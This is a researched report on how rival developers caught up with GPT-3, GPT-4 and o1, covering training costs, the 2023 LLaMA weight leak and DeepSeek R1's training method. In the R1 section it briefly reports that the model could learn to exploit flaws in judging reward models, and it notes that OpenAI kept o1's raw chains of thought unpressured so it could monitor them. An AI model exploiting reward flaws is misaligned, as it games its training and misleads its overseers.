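Cottier estimates that the compute for the final training run cost about $12 million for OpenAI's GPT-3, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million, and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B, with a range of $1.5 million to $2.3 million. Including experiments and failed attempts, his estimates rise to $49 million for GPT-3 ($15 million to $130 million) and $6 million for OPT-175B ($4 million to $10 million). These totals are less certain because he derived them from the final-run costs using a multiplier based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11.

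The followers of 2022 used about as much computation as GPT-3 or more, so they did not save money by doing less arithmetic. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). BLOOM has 176 billion weights and was trained on 366 billion tokens, which comes to 3.9 × 10^23 operations (FLOP). The same calculation gives 3.1 × 10^23 for GLM-130B, almost exactly GPT-3's figure.

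The operations had become cheaper, mainly because of better chips. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, which can do at most 125 trillion operations a second. Meta used its successor, the A100, which can do 312 trillion and has more than twice the memory. Google's cloud service rented out the two chips at similar prices. Meta also reported getting 47% of the theoretical maximum out of its chips, against 21% for GPT-3, though Cottier warns that laboratories may not measure this percentage in the same way. Multiplying the gains in chip speed and in the percentage achieved gives a factor of 5.6, which accounts for most of the sevenfold fall in cost.

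Electricity use gives a rough check that does not depend on rental prices. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, 324 for OPT-175B and 433 for BLOOM. Zeng and colleagues report 442 for GLM-130B. The later teams therefore used between a quarter and just over a third as much electricity as GPT-3 took to train a model of the same class.

In March 2022, too late for Meta to benefit, DeepMind published new scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as its size and training data grow. The laws implied that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little data. Cottier calculates from them that a model with only 15 billion weights could match GPT-3 with a third of the compute if it were trained on 1.2 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. BLOOM's team was in the middle of its training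 run when the laws appeared and responded by training on another 25 billion tokens.

### Chips first, then people who know how to use them

Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle for followers and expertise as the second. He estimates that an average project's total compute cost is 16 times its salary bill, with a range of 3 to 81. He also estimates that gathering GPT-3's raw training text would have cost about $660,000, which is small compared with either project's compute cost.

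EleutherAI is Cottier's clearest case of a team short of chips. It wanted to replicate GPT-3 and had free use of machines from CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted its hardware tested. CoreWeave could not supply enough of them, and GPT-NeoX-20B ended up with no more than a third of GPT-3's training compute and clearly worse results. Sid Black, who did most of the work on the model, put the chance that the group had the necessary skill at 40–50%. Cottier thinks that is too high but still puts the chance above 20%.

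The history of GLM-130B illustrates both shortages. The group at Tsinghua University conceived the project in December 2021 and could not find an organisation willing to pay for a large model and then give it away. In January it got a few chips for test runs, and Zeng and colleagues admit they had "significantly underestimated the technical difficulties". More than 30 preliminary trials failed. In one case, different parts of the system shuffled the data differently, so the model trained on mismatched inputs and answers for a week before the team found out. Zhipu offered its chips on 26 April, and the main run began ten days later.

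Even a team with plenty of chips needed people who could keep a training run going. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100 GPUs, and over two months hardware failures forced Zhang and colleagues to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. The model also repeatedly began to get worse during training. Each time, they went back to an earlier saved version and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

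BLOOM had only one such episode, and the model recovered quickly. Le Scao and colleagues had seen a smaller trial model break down beyond repair on V100 chips, and suspected the 16-bit number format, which cannot hold very large values. They solved the problem by switching to another 16-bit format with a much wider range, which the A100 supports. Without the better chips, the team would have needed more expertise to solve it.

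Cottier's own cost model blurs the ranking further. Suppose a developer rents A100s at the list price and uses them perfectly. GPT-3's training compute then costs about $0.82 million. The real bill is

$0.82 million × K × D / U,

where K is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run, D is the price the developer pays as a share of the list price, and U is the share of the chips' maximum speed that it achieves. A leading laboratory with its own machines might have K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, and pay about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, and pay $8.6 million for the same model.

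Cottier concludes that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 on about $2 million, whereas four people with two years' experience between them might manage it with $10 million. Much of the compute spending therefore compensates for inexperience. His comparison of compute costs with salaries doesn't capture this, because a salary bill doesn't show how hard it is to find experienced people.

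### Sponsors and free software

By Cottier's ranking, the three things that helped followers most were publicity about what GPT-3 could do, sponsored compute, and free software for training large models. Sponsorship determined which developers without large budgets could take part. Two French state agencies granted BLOOM computer time worth about €3 million, and Le Scao and colleagues used 384 A100 GPUs on a public supercomputer for three and a half months. More than 1,200 people registered for the project and hundreds contributed. In China, a government-sponsored laboratory supplied computing support for ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

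Sponsors rarely advance the state of the art this way. They brought academic and independent groups in the West to about the level OpenAI had reached in 2020. Those groups were far from able to match PaLM, which Google had published a month before OPT-175B and which Cottier calls clearly much better than GPT-3.

The free software came largely from companies that were building large models. OpenAI did not release the code it had used to spread GPT-3's training over thousands of chips. Nvidia provided a substitute, Megatron-LM, and in April 2021 its researchers and their co-authors published a paper explaining how to combine several ways of dividing up the work. Microsoft offered a similar tool, DeepSpeed. The developers of BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B used both. Zhang and colleagues set OPT-175B's starting weights by following Nvidia's example code for a GPT-3 with 175 billion weights.

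Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which the pieces needed to reproduce a private model gradually become available as others publish tools, data and smaller models. He guesses that the earlier lack of ready-made code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks. OpenAI also contributed to the cascade. Cottier estimates that knowing all of a GPT-3-like model's settings saves a follower 8% of the total compute cost, with a range of 1% to 20%.

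### Knowing that scale was worth paying for

Google and DeepMind had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI published it. Cottier argues that they did not realize how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improved with size. OpenAI had published scaling laws in January 2020, but research directors could not use a formula for prediction errors to work out what a model would be good for. GPT-3 could take on new tasks after seeing a few examples, which made the benefit of larger models much easier to see.

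Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" but that she was unsure it would have been a priority. Google took an estimated 18 months from GPT-3's publication to surpass it with PaLM, more than twice as long as DeepMind. Cottier attributes the difference to attention, since DeepMind was already looking at scale more seriously. Turc also gave him some evidence against this, saying she thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but did not think it had surprised cutting-edge researchers.

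The demonstration explains only part of DeepMind's speed. Irving had joined from OpenAI in October 2019, and he says work on scaling up began soon afterwards as part of his AI safety research. He says GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", but Cottier could not tell whether that push came from inside knowledge, the paper or the excitement that followed. Staff movement may also have helped, though nothing in Irving's account suggests that he brought OpenAI's secrets with him.

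OpenAI's method became famous only once people could try GPT-3, weeks after the May 2020 paper describing it, which OpenAI had deliberately written to avoid hype. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July 2020, then rose sharply. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from that month and found that the most popular ones came from early users showing GPT-3 writing working code.

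Relative to all Google searches, interest was highest in China, with South Korea at about a third of China's level and the United States at about a ninth. This ranking is poor evidence of what persuaded Naver or Baidu to invest in their 2021 models, because few people in China use Google and those who do are not typical.

Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, someone else would have reached the same point about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. He first estimated how far ahead of schedule GPT-3 was. He got 25 months from the average trend in training compute, two from the upper edge of the trend, and 12 from one researcher's remark. Weighting these 30%, 50% and 20% gave 11 months, which he cut to six by judgement, partly because of what Turc had said.

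An average of two, 12 and 25 depends heavily on the weights, which were chosen by intuition. The announcement dates give the estimate some independent support. No other developer announced a comparable model for a year after GPT-3. That is long enough to have started from nothing after reading the paper, so probably nobody was already about to publish one. If the estimate is right, complete silence about GPT-3 would have gained OpenAI only about six months on its strongest rivals.

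### Rapid for whom?

DeepMind's seven months was fast for a laboratory that started with nearly everything it needed, and Cottier calls that speed unusual. Most others took a year or more. He is 85% confident that every similar model publicly developed in the two years after GPT-3 involved a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million. Universities and state agencies took part only as partners of such companies. These findings cover only public models, so they leave out anything that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was training privately.

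More people became able to run a GPT-3-like model than to build one. Cottier thinks that once OPT-175B and BLOOM were out, hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run such a model on their own. In mid-2022, they were getting roughly the capability that GPT-3 had in May 2020.

The study emphasizes compute partly because Cottier selected models by their training compute, which meant that every developer on his list had to be able to afford a lot of it. Using DeepMind's new scaling laws, he calculated that an efficient model could match GPT-3 with 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, barely over his threshold. A rival to GPT-3 trained with slightly better methods would have fallen below the threshold and been excluded. He accepts that the threshold is a flawed proxy for capability.

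GPT-3 may also have been unusually hard to copy. Small companies soon offered rivals to DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI announced in 2022. When a reader raised this, Cottier replied that one of them, Stable Diffusion, had needed about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and ran on chips up to six times as cost-effective, which would make it up to about 36 times cheaper to train. This fits his view that compute determines how fast followers catch up, but it also makes the two years it took to match GPT-3 weak evidence about cheaper systems. He said that if language models turned out not to be typical, his confidence in the general claims would shift by about 20 percentage points.

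Cottier had low to medium confidence in his forecasts. He gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models than in the previous three years, and a 65% chance that Google would release fewer of its best models. He also expected about 20 more developers to build GPT-3-like models by August 2024. Based on the fall in costs alone, he would have expected 100, but he lowered the number by intuition to account for the shortage of skilled people.

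Cottier left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part so far. He had come across no case of either, and two security specialists at Anthropic could not think of a real theft of a model. That is thin evidence. The followers' own records are better evidence that they did not steal GPT-3's weights, because a team that had the weights would not have needed 30 failed trials or 35 restarts to produce a model no better than GPT-3. The records cannot rule out stolen know-how, but OpenAI had already published the main points of its method. Cottier expected theft to become more tempting as models improved and developers kept them closed, until for the most capable hackers it might cost less to steal a model than to train one.

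## The LLaMA weight leak of 2023 as a natural experiment

Cottier had found no leaked language model by 2022, but one leaked in March 2023. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023, and seven days later anyone could download the weights. We can compare what outsiders did before and after they had a good model on their own machines. The comparison bears on Kokotajlo's expectation that leaks would stay rare, and on the prediction that theft would help followers little if the leaders were ahead because of scale.

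### How the weights got out

Meta published LLaMA's code but tried to control who got the weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and companies could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence ruled out commercial use. Meta had a recent reason for caution. In November 2022 it had openly released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, and shut it down three days later because its invented references appalled scientists, as Goldman (2024) recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*.

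On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a link to download LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The files spread through BitTorrent, where downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. It sent takedown requests to sites that posted the model, but copies kept circulating. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the attempt to restrict LLaMA "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". At the time, a spokesperson acknowledged to CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) quoted Vice's description of the incident as the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

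In a US Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that with such "seemingly minimal protections" Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, and whether Meta had considered letting researchers query the model on Meta's machines instead. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 that way, and nobody is known to have leaked its weights.

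### Better than GPT-3, well short of GPT-4

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, trained only on publicly available data. Filtered web pages made up 82% of the data, and the rest was computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and Stack Exchange questions and answers. The two smaller models were trained on 1 trillion tokens each and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion each, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Training a small model for this long takes more compute than training a larger one to the same level of performance, but the small model then takes less compute to run.

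LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth as many weights. Its training took about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, estimated at six operations per weight per training token. That is a quarter of GPT-3's total, close to the one-third that Cottier had calculated for a model of about this size.

The table's scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which appeared in the same month as the leak. The scores for the other models come from Touvron and colleagues. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

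| Model | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Short programs (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9 | not given | not given |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 46.9 | 17.8 | 15.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.4 | 50.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0 | 57.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 92.0 | 67.0 |

GPT-4's mathematics score is somewhat inflated because OpenAI trained the model on some of that benchmark's practice problems. Even so, the largest LLaMA was behind GPT-3.5 on all three tests and much further behind GPT-4. When Touvron and colleagues briefly trained it to follow instructions, its exam score rose to 68.9, which they described as "still far from the state-of-the-art".

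The leak therefore gave the public nothing more capable than GPT-3.5, which was already available through ChatGPT. But people could now run a model privately, modify it, and ask it questions that ChatGPT would refuse to answer. The leak greatly widened access to a capable model within weeks, but it did not change the distance to the frontier, which depended on the models OpenAI and Meta had already built.

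### What outsiders did with the weights

The first obstacle was hardware. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an Apple laptop. It stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, a technique called quantization, which shrinks the 7-billion-parameter model to about 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8. The programmer Simon Willison had the smaller model running on his laptop that night and the larger one the next morning. Willison (2023) wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that he had expected to wait a few more years before he could run anything like GPT-3, then nearly three years old, on hardware he owned.

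By 12 March somebody had run the 7-billion-parameter model on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, at about ten seconds per token. The next day somebody else ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. These were engineering demonstrations more than useful tools, and the 7-billion-parameter model was also the one that scored below GPT-3 on the exam questions.

Others adapted the model, a process known as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further on new examples. A memo written inside Google in April, and published by Patel and Ahmad (2023) in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, lists several of these projects with their training costs:

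| Date (2023) | Project | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Alpaca, from Stanford | under $600, including data |
| Late March | Vicuna, from several universities | $300 |
| 25 March | GPT4All, from the company Nomic | $100 |
| 28 March | LLaMA-Adapter | one hour of training |
| 3 April | Koala, from Berkeley | $100 |

The Alpaca figure comes from *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The team spent less than $500 on example answers from an OpenAI model and less than $100 on training. The memo dates Vicuna to 19 March, but the announcement it links to is dated 30 March.

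A method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, helped keep prices low. A typical table of weights in LLaMA-7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves the table unchanged and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by r and the other r by 4,096. If r is 8, developers need to train only 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. They could also share the correction without sharing Meta's weights, and the Google memo argued that this put it outside Meta's licence.

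These costs exclude the most expensive step, training the original model. Taori and colleagues used eight A100 chips for three hours, or 24 chip-hours. Meta had spent 82,432 chip-hours on the model they started from, about 3,400 times as many. At the highest price per chip-hour that the Stanford team could have paid, Meta's run would have cost about $340,000, and the run for the 65-billion-parameter model about $4.3 million. Downloading the weights saved the tinkerers that money and the failed experiments that preceded those runs. In *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (The Stanford Daily, 2023), Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's developers, credited much of its performance to LLaMA and said that "the base language model is still a key bottleneck".

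### The memo's forecast

Fortune (2023) identified the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, or lasting protection against competitors, because outsiders were improving free models faster and for far less money. He thought the best of these models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and that customers would not pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models and learn from what outsiders did with them. He also thought secrecy was pointless while senior researchers kept leaving for competitors.

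Sernau noticed that Meta benefited from its own leak. Thousands of people were now improving a design that Meta owned, and Meta could use their improvements in its products. In the early strategy writing, a leak hurts the leader. Meta was not the leader, and it was not selling access to LLaMA, so free copies took no sales from it.

Some of the evidence for parity with ChatGPT was weak. Sernau reported that in more than half of comparisons, people either preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference. This figure counts ties in Koala's favour, so ChatGPT could still have won most of the comparisons that had a winner. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepted that the memo was real but rejected its conclusions, according to The Verge's *That Google memo about having “no moat” in AI was real*.

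Later measurements support Hassabis. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, tested old models on four benchmarks and combined the scores. Llama-2-70B, the best open-weight model of mid-2023, got 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. Of the open-weight models they tested, the first to match GPT-3.5 Turbo was Meta's Llama-3.1-405B in July 2024, 15 months after the memo. Meta achieved this with an enormous new training run, whereas Sernau had written that "giant models are slowing us down". Customers also kept paying for models when many free ones were available. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026 above $65 billion.

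The memo was more accurate about what small teams could do. Cheap fine-tuning did let individuals customise models, and many uses don't need the best model available.

### If nobody had leaked it

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and for commercial use by all but the largest companies. If Meta would have done this without the leak, the leak gave the public open access to a good Meta model four and a half months early.

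The leak did influence Meta's decision, though. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, told Goldman that demand for the leaked model had surprised the company's leaders. People wrote to him, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, urging them to release the next version openly, and the leaders debated it in weekly calls. Zuckerberg consulted supporters and opponents before deciding. Without the leak, the opponents might have prevented the release, or at least delayed it.

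But Meta was already inclined towards openness. Before he took the job in 2013, LeCun asked whether Facebook would share its research, and in 2022 Meta gave researchers the weights of OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3. The leak probably hastened a decision Meta was already leaning towards, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

Other models would have filled part of the gap. By 16 March, a version of BLOOM with 7 billion weights also ran on a laptop, at 16 tokens a second (Willison, 2023). The chip company Cerebras released models it had trained from scratch on 28 March. By late June, Willison (2023) had run two more freely licensed models, RedPajama and MPT-30B, on his own machine. But the early substitutes were weaker. Cottier had judged even the full-sized BLOOM very likely worse than GPT-3 overall. The laptop version of BLOOM also relied on software that LLaMA had prompted Gerganov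 to write.

Some of the work that followed the leak did not need it. Stanford's Alpaca would probably have appeared in March 2023 anyway. Its researchers were the sort of people Meta had invited to apply for access, and they asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights of their own, which they would hardly have done with a pirated copy. Companies could not lawfully build products on the leaked files, so they had to wait for Llama 2. The leak most helped hobbyists and independent developers who would not have qualified for access and were not much concerned about the licence.

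Staff moves also complicate the comparison. Two of the LLaMA paper's authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left Meta in 2023 to start the French company Mistral with Arthur Mensch, who described their plans to Gil in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) reports that their first model, Mistral 7B, beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on every benchmark compared. Its developers knew how to build such a model from scratch, which they could not have learned so quickly from the leaked weights. A before-and-after comparison that credited the leak with all progress in open-weight models after March 2023 would wrongly include theirs.

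### Later releases that nobody authorised

Mistral had a leak of its own in late January 2024, when an unknown user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built by training Llama 2 further. In early tests by users, it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open-weight model, and was second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark, according to The Decoder.

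Mistral, like Meta with LLaMA, had given copies of its model to outsiders, and one of them passed a copy on. The leak did Mistral little harm because the model was about four months old and the company had moved on. The watermark may have helped trace the source, but it could not be used to recover the file.

Microsoft also failed to withdraw a model after releasing it. In April 2024 its researchers released WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, as described in 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

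As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a closed frontier model's weights getting out. The closest is a breach at Anthropic in April 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, reported that outsiders had reached the company's Mythos model by guessing where it was located. Although the headline uses the word "leaked", the reported breach involved access to the model, not copying of its weights. A company can cut off unauthorised users of its own machines, but it cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's.

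### From a shared model to a guarded one

LLaMA's leak is poor evidence about how hard it is to steal a model that its developer keeps in-house. Suppose each person with a copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. With 20 people, it is 2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a model that a company sends to researchers around the world will probably leak even if nearly all of them are careful. A closed laboratory can limit how many people have access and monitor them, though it may also attract much more determined thieves.

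The leak is more informative about what happens after weights become public. Outside developers got LLaMA running on cheap hardware within ten days and retrained it for a few hundred dollars, and neither takedown requests nor licence terms stopped them. The same should hold for a stolen frontier model that somebody publishes, except that a larger model would need better hardware.

A frontier model would also be worth far more to a thief. Anyone who had obtained GPT-4's weights in March 2023 would have matched the public frontier that day, whereas holders of LLaMA were behind GPT-3.5. It is less clear how long a thief could stay level. The people who adapted LLaMA did not go on to train a frontier model, but most of them lacked the chips, so their record doesn't show what a large company or a government would manage. Such a thief would probably also keep the weights secret, and so would not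 get the free help that made LLaMA improve so quickly.

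## Case studies of catch-up when the method was kept secret, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI had published its method for GPT-3, but it kept the methods secret for GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, and for o1, its first reasoning model, released in September 2024. Kokotajlo had expected leading companies to become more secretive as the stakes rose. Bostrom had expected a demonstration to help followers, though he thought a follower that had to change its approach might still need many months. The two releases help test both expectations, because outsiders could see what each model did but not how OpenAI had built it.

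### GPT-4

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the same kind of neural network as GPT-3, trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data and then adjusted using feedback from human raters. The company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data composition and training method, citing competition and safety. Cottier's forecast that the big laboratories would publish less came true for OpenAI within months.

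OpenAI did reveal that scale was still paying off. Its engineers had fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

The GPT-4 Technical Report described a curve in which the error in predicting text falls as training compute grows, down to a level that no amount of compute can reduce. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. OpenAI plotted it with GPT-4's compute set to 1, which hid the real figure. Epoch AI has since estimated that figure at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 70 times the compute used for GPT-3. Rivals could not work out the training cost from the report, but they could see that a far larger model had performed as well as OpenAI predicted from small ones, which made a similar run a safer investment.

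Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023, less than nine months after GPT-4. On the MMLU exam questions, Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% to GPT-4's 87.3% when each model made 32 attempts at a question, but 83.7% to GPT-4's 86.4% in the usual format with five worked examples. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 more clearly on 4 March 2024, scoring 86.8% in the usual format. Meta followed on 23 July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 87.3%.

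The date when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4 is less certain. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by at most 14 months since 2023, which implies that one had reached GPT-4's level by about May 2024. On Cloutier and colleagues' measure, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew level with GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, in December 2024, when its DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. All these dates are approximate. Epoch AI's plausible range for the original GPT-4 is 118.6 to 130.4 on its index, almost as wide as the gap between GPT-4 and the reasoning model that DeepSeek released nearly two years later.

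Followers had become faster despite the secrecy, judging by publication dates. Gopher, the first model clearly better than GPT-3, appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, whereas Claude 3 Opus appeared 12 months after GPT-4. The improvement may disappear when measured by completion dates. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus about 19 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. DeepMind finished Gopher about 14 months after OpenAI probably finished GPT-3. The 19 months for Claude 3 includes any delay between its completion and release, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how long that was.

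Catching up was also easier because the public frontier hardly moved. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI spent much of this period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of more capable. A developer that matched the original GPT-4 in early 2024 was therefore close to the public frontier, which would not have been true if OpenAI had kept making its models more capable.

### What OpenAI gave away about o1

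A reasoning model works through a problem in a long written chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on 12 September, introduced o1 and announced the release of an early version, o1-preview. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on the first attempt, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and o1 solved 74.4%.

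Rivals learned from the announcement that OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with longer thinking, so rivals had reason to spend heavily on both. OpenAI also described how o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was failing, and it published several sample chains of thought.

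The pattern of o1-preview's results also suggested that its training relied on problems whose answers a computer can check. The gains were large in mathematics, programming and science, but human testers did not prefer it to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

OpenAI did not disclose what it rewarded, which problems it trained the model on, how much compute it used or whether the model searched through branching alternatives. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead. It wanted to keep the raw chains free of training pressure so that it could monitor them, and it listed "competitive advantage" among its other reasons. In the safety report for the full o1 that December, OpenAI (2024) again described the training only as large-scale reinforcement learning.

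### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, with its weights and a paper explaining the method. The later, peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, and the finished R1. DeepSeek built both on the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

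R1-Zero learned by trial and error alone, with no worked examples of reasoning. The team collected about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. A mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 otherwise, and a program had to pass a set of tests. The model earned a second reward of equal weight for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

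At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The team scored every answer against the other answers to the same question, a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward and A is its advantage. If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. A cap limits the effect of any single update, and a penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy of itself.

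If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a base model that already solves hard problems sometimes. DeepSeek found this when it tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which repeated themselves and made no real progress.

The older standard method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers, which saves memory and compute. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI showed o1.

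Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the team trained R1 in four stages:

1. They sampled correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a readable style, and fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of them.
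2. They repeated the reinforcement learning on checkable questions, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They had the resulting model answer many more questions and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. They added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
4. They ran reinforcement learning again on a mixture of tasks. For open-ended requests, the reward came from other models trained to judge helpfulness and safety.

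The team used the judging models only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because R1 could learn to exploit their flaws if it trained with them for longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that rewards from judging models are feasible only once the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid.

| Version | AIME 2024 (% solved) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (% of answers preferred) |
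|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

AlpacaEval compares answers to everyday requests. R1-Zero was already within two points of R1 in mathematics, so most of the reasoning ability came from trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The later stages mainly made the model pleasant to use.

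The reasoning training was cheap for a company that already had the base model. Guo and colleagues put its cost at $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had spent on the base model.

### How close R1 came to o1

On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of R1, and let users read its reasoning in full. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, it beat o1-preview on the AIME by 52.5% to 44.6% but did worse on graduate-level science questions.

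The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for the full o1, and was almost level with it in competitive programming. It was further behind on graduate-level science (71.5% to 75.7%) and well behind on a test of obscure facts (30.1% to 47.0%). Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. DeepSeek may also have trained on some questions from older tests without noticing. However, R1 did well on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after its base model's data ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain its ability.

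Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, ranked R1 joint first with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model four days after R1's release. But in tests by Cloutier and colleagues, R1 was 12.1 points behind o1, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an update in May 2025. They also say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger reasoning model, a month before R1 appeared.

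| | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date shown | 14 March 2023 | 12 September 2024 |
| Disclosed | Type of network, next-token prediction, human feedback, predictable gains from scale, scores | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought, gains from more training and longer thinking, sample chains, scores |
| Withheld | Size, hardware, compute, data, training method | Users' raw chains of thought, rewards, data, compute, training method |
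| Matched by | Google, December 2023 (on some measures); Anthropic, March 2024; a Chinese developer, by about May 2024; Meta, July 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 (mathematics and competitive programming) or May 2025 (a broader set of tests) |

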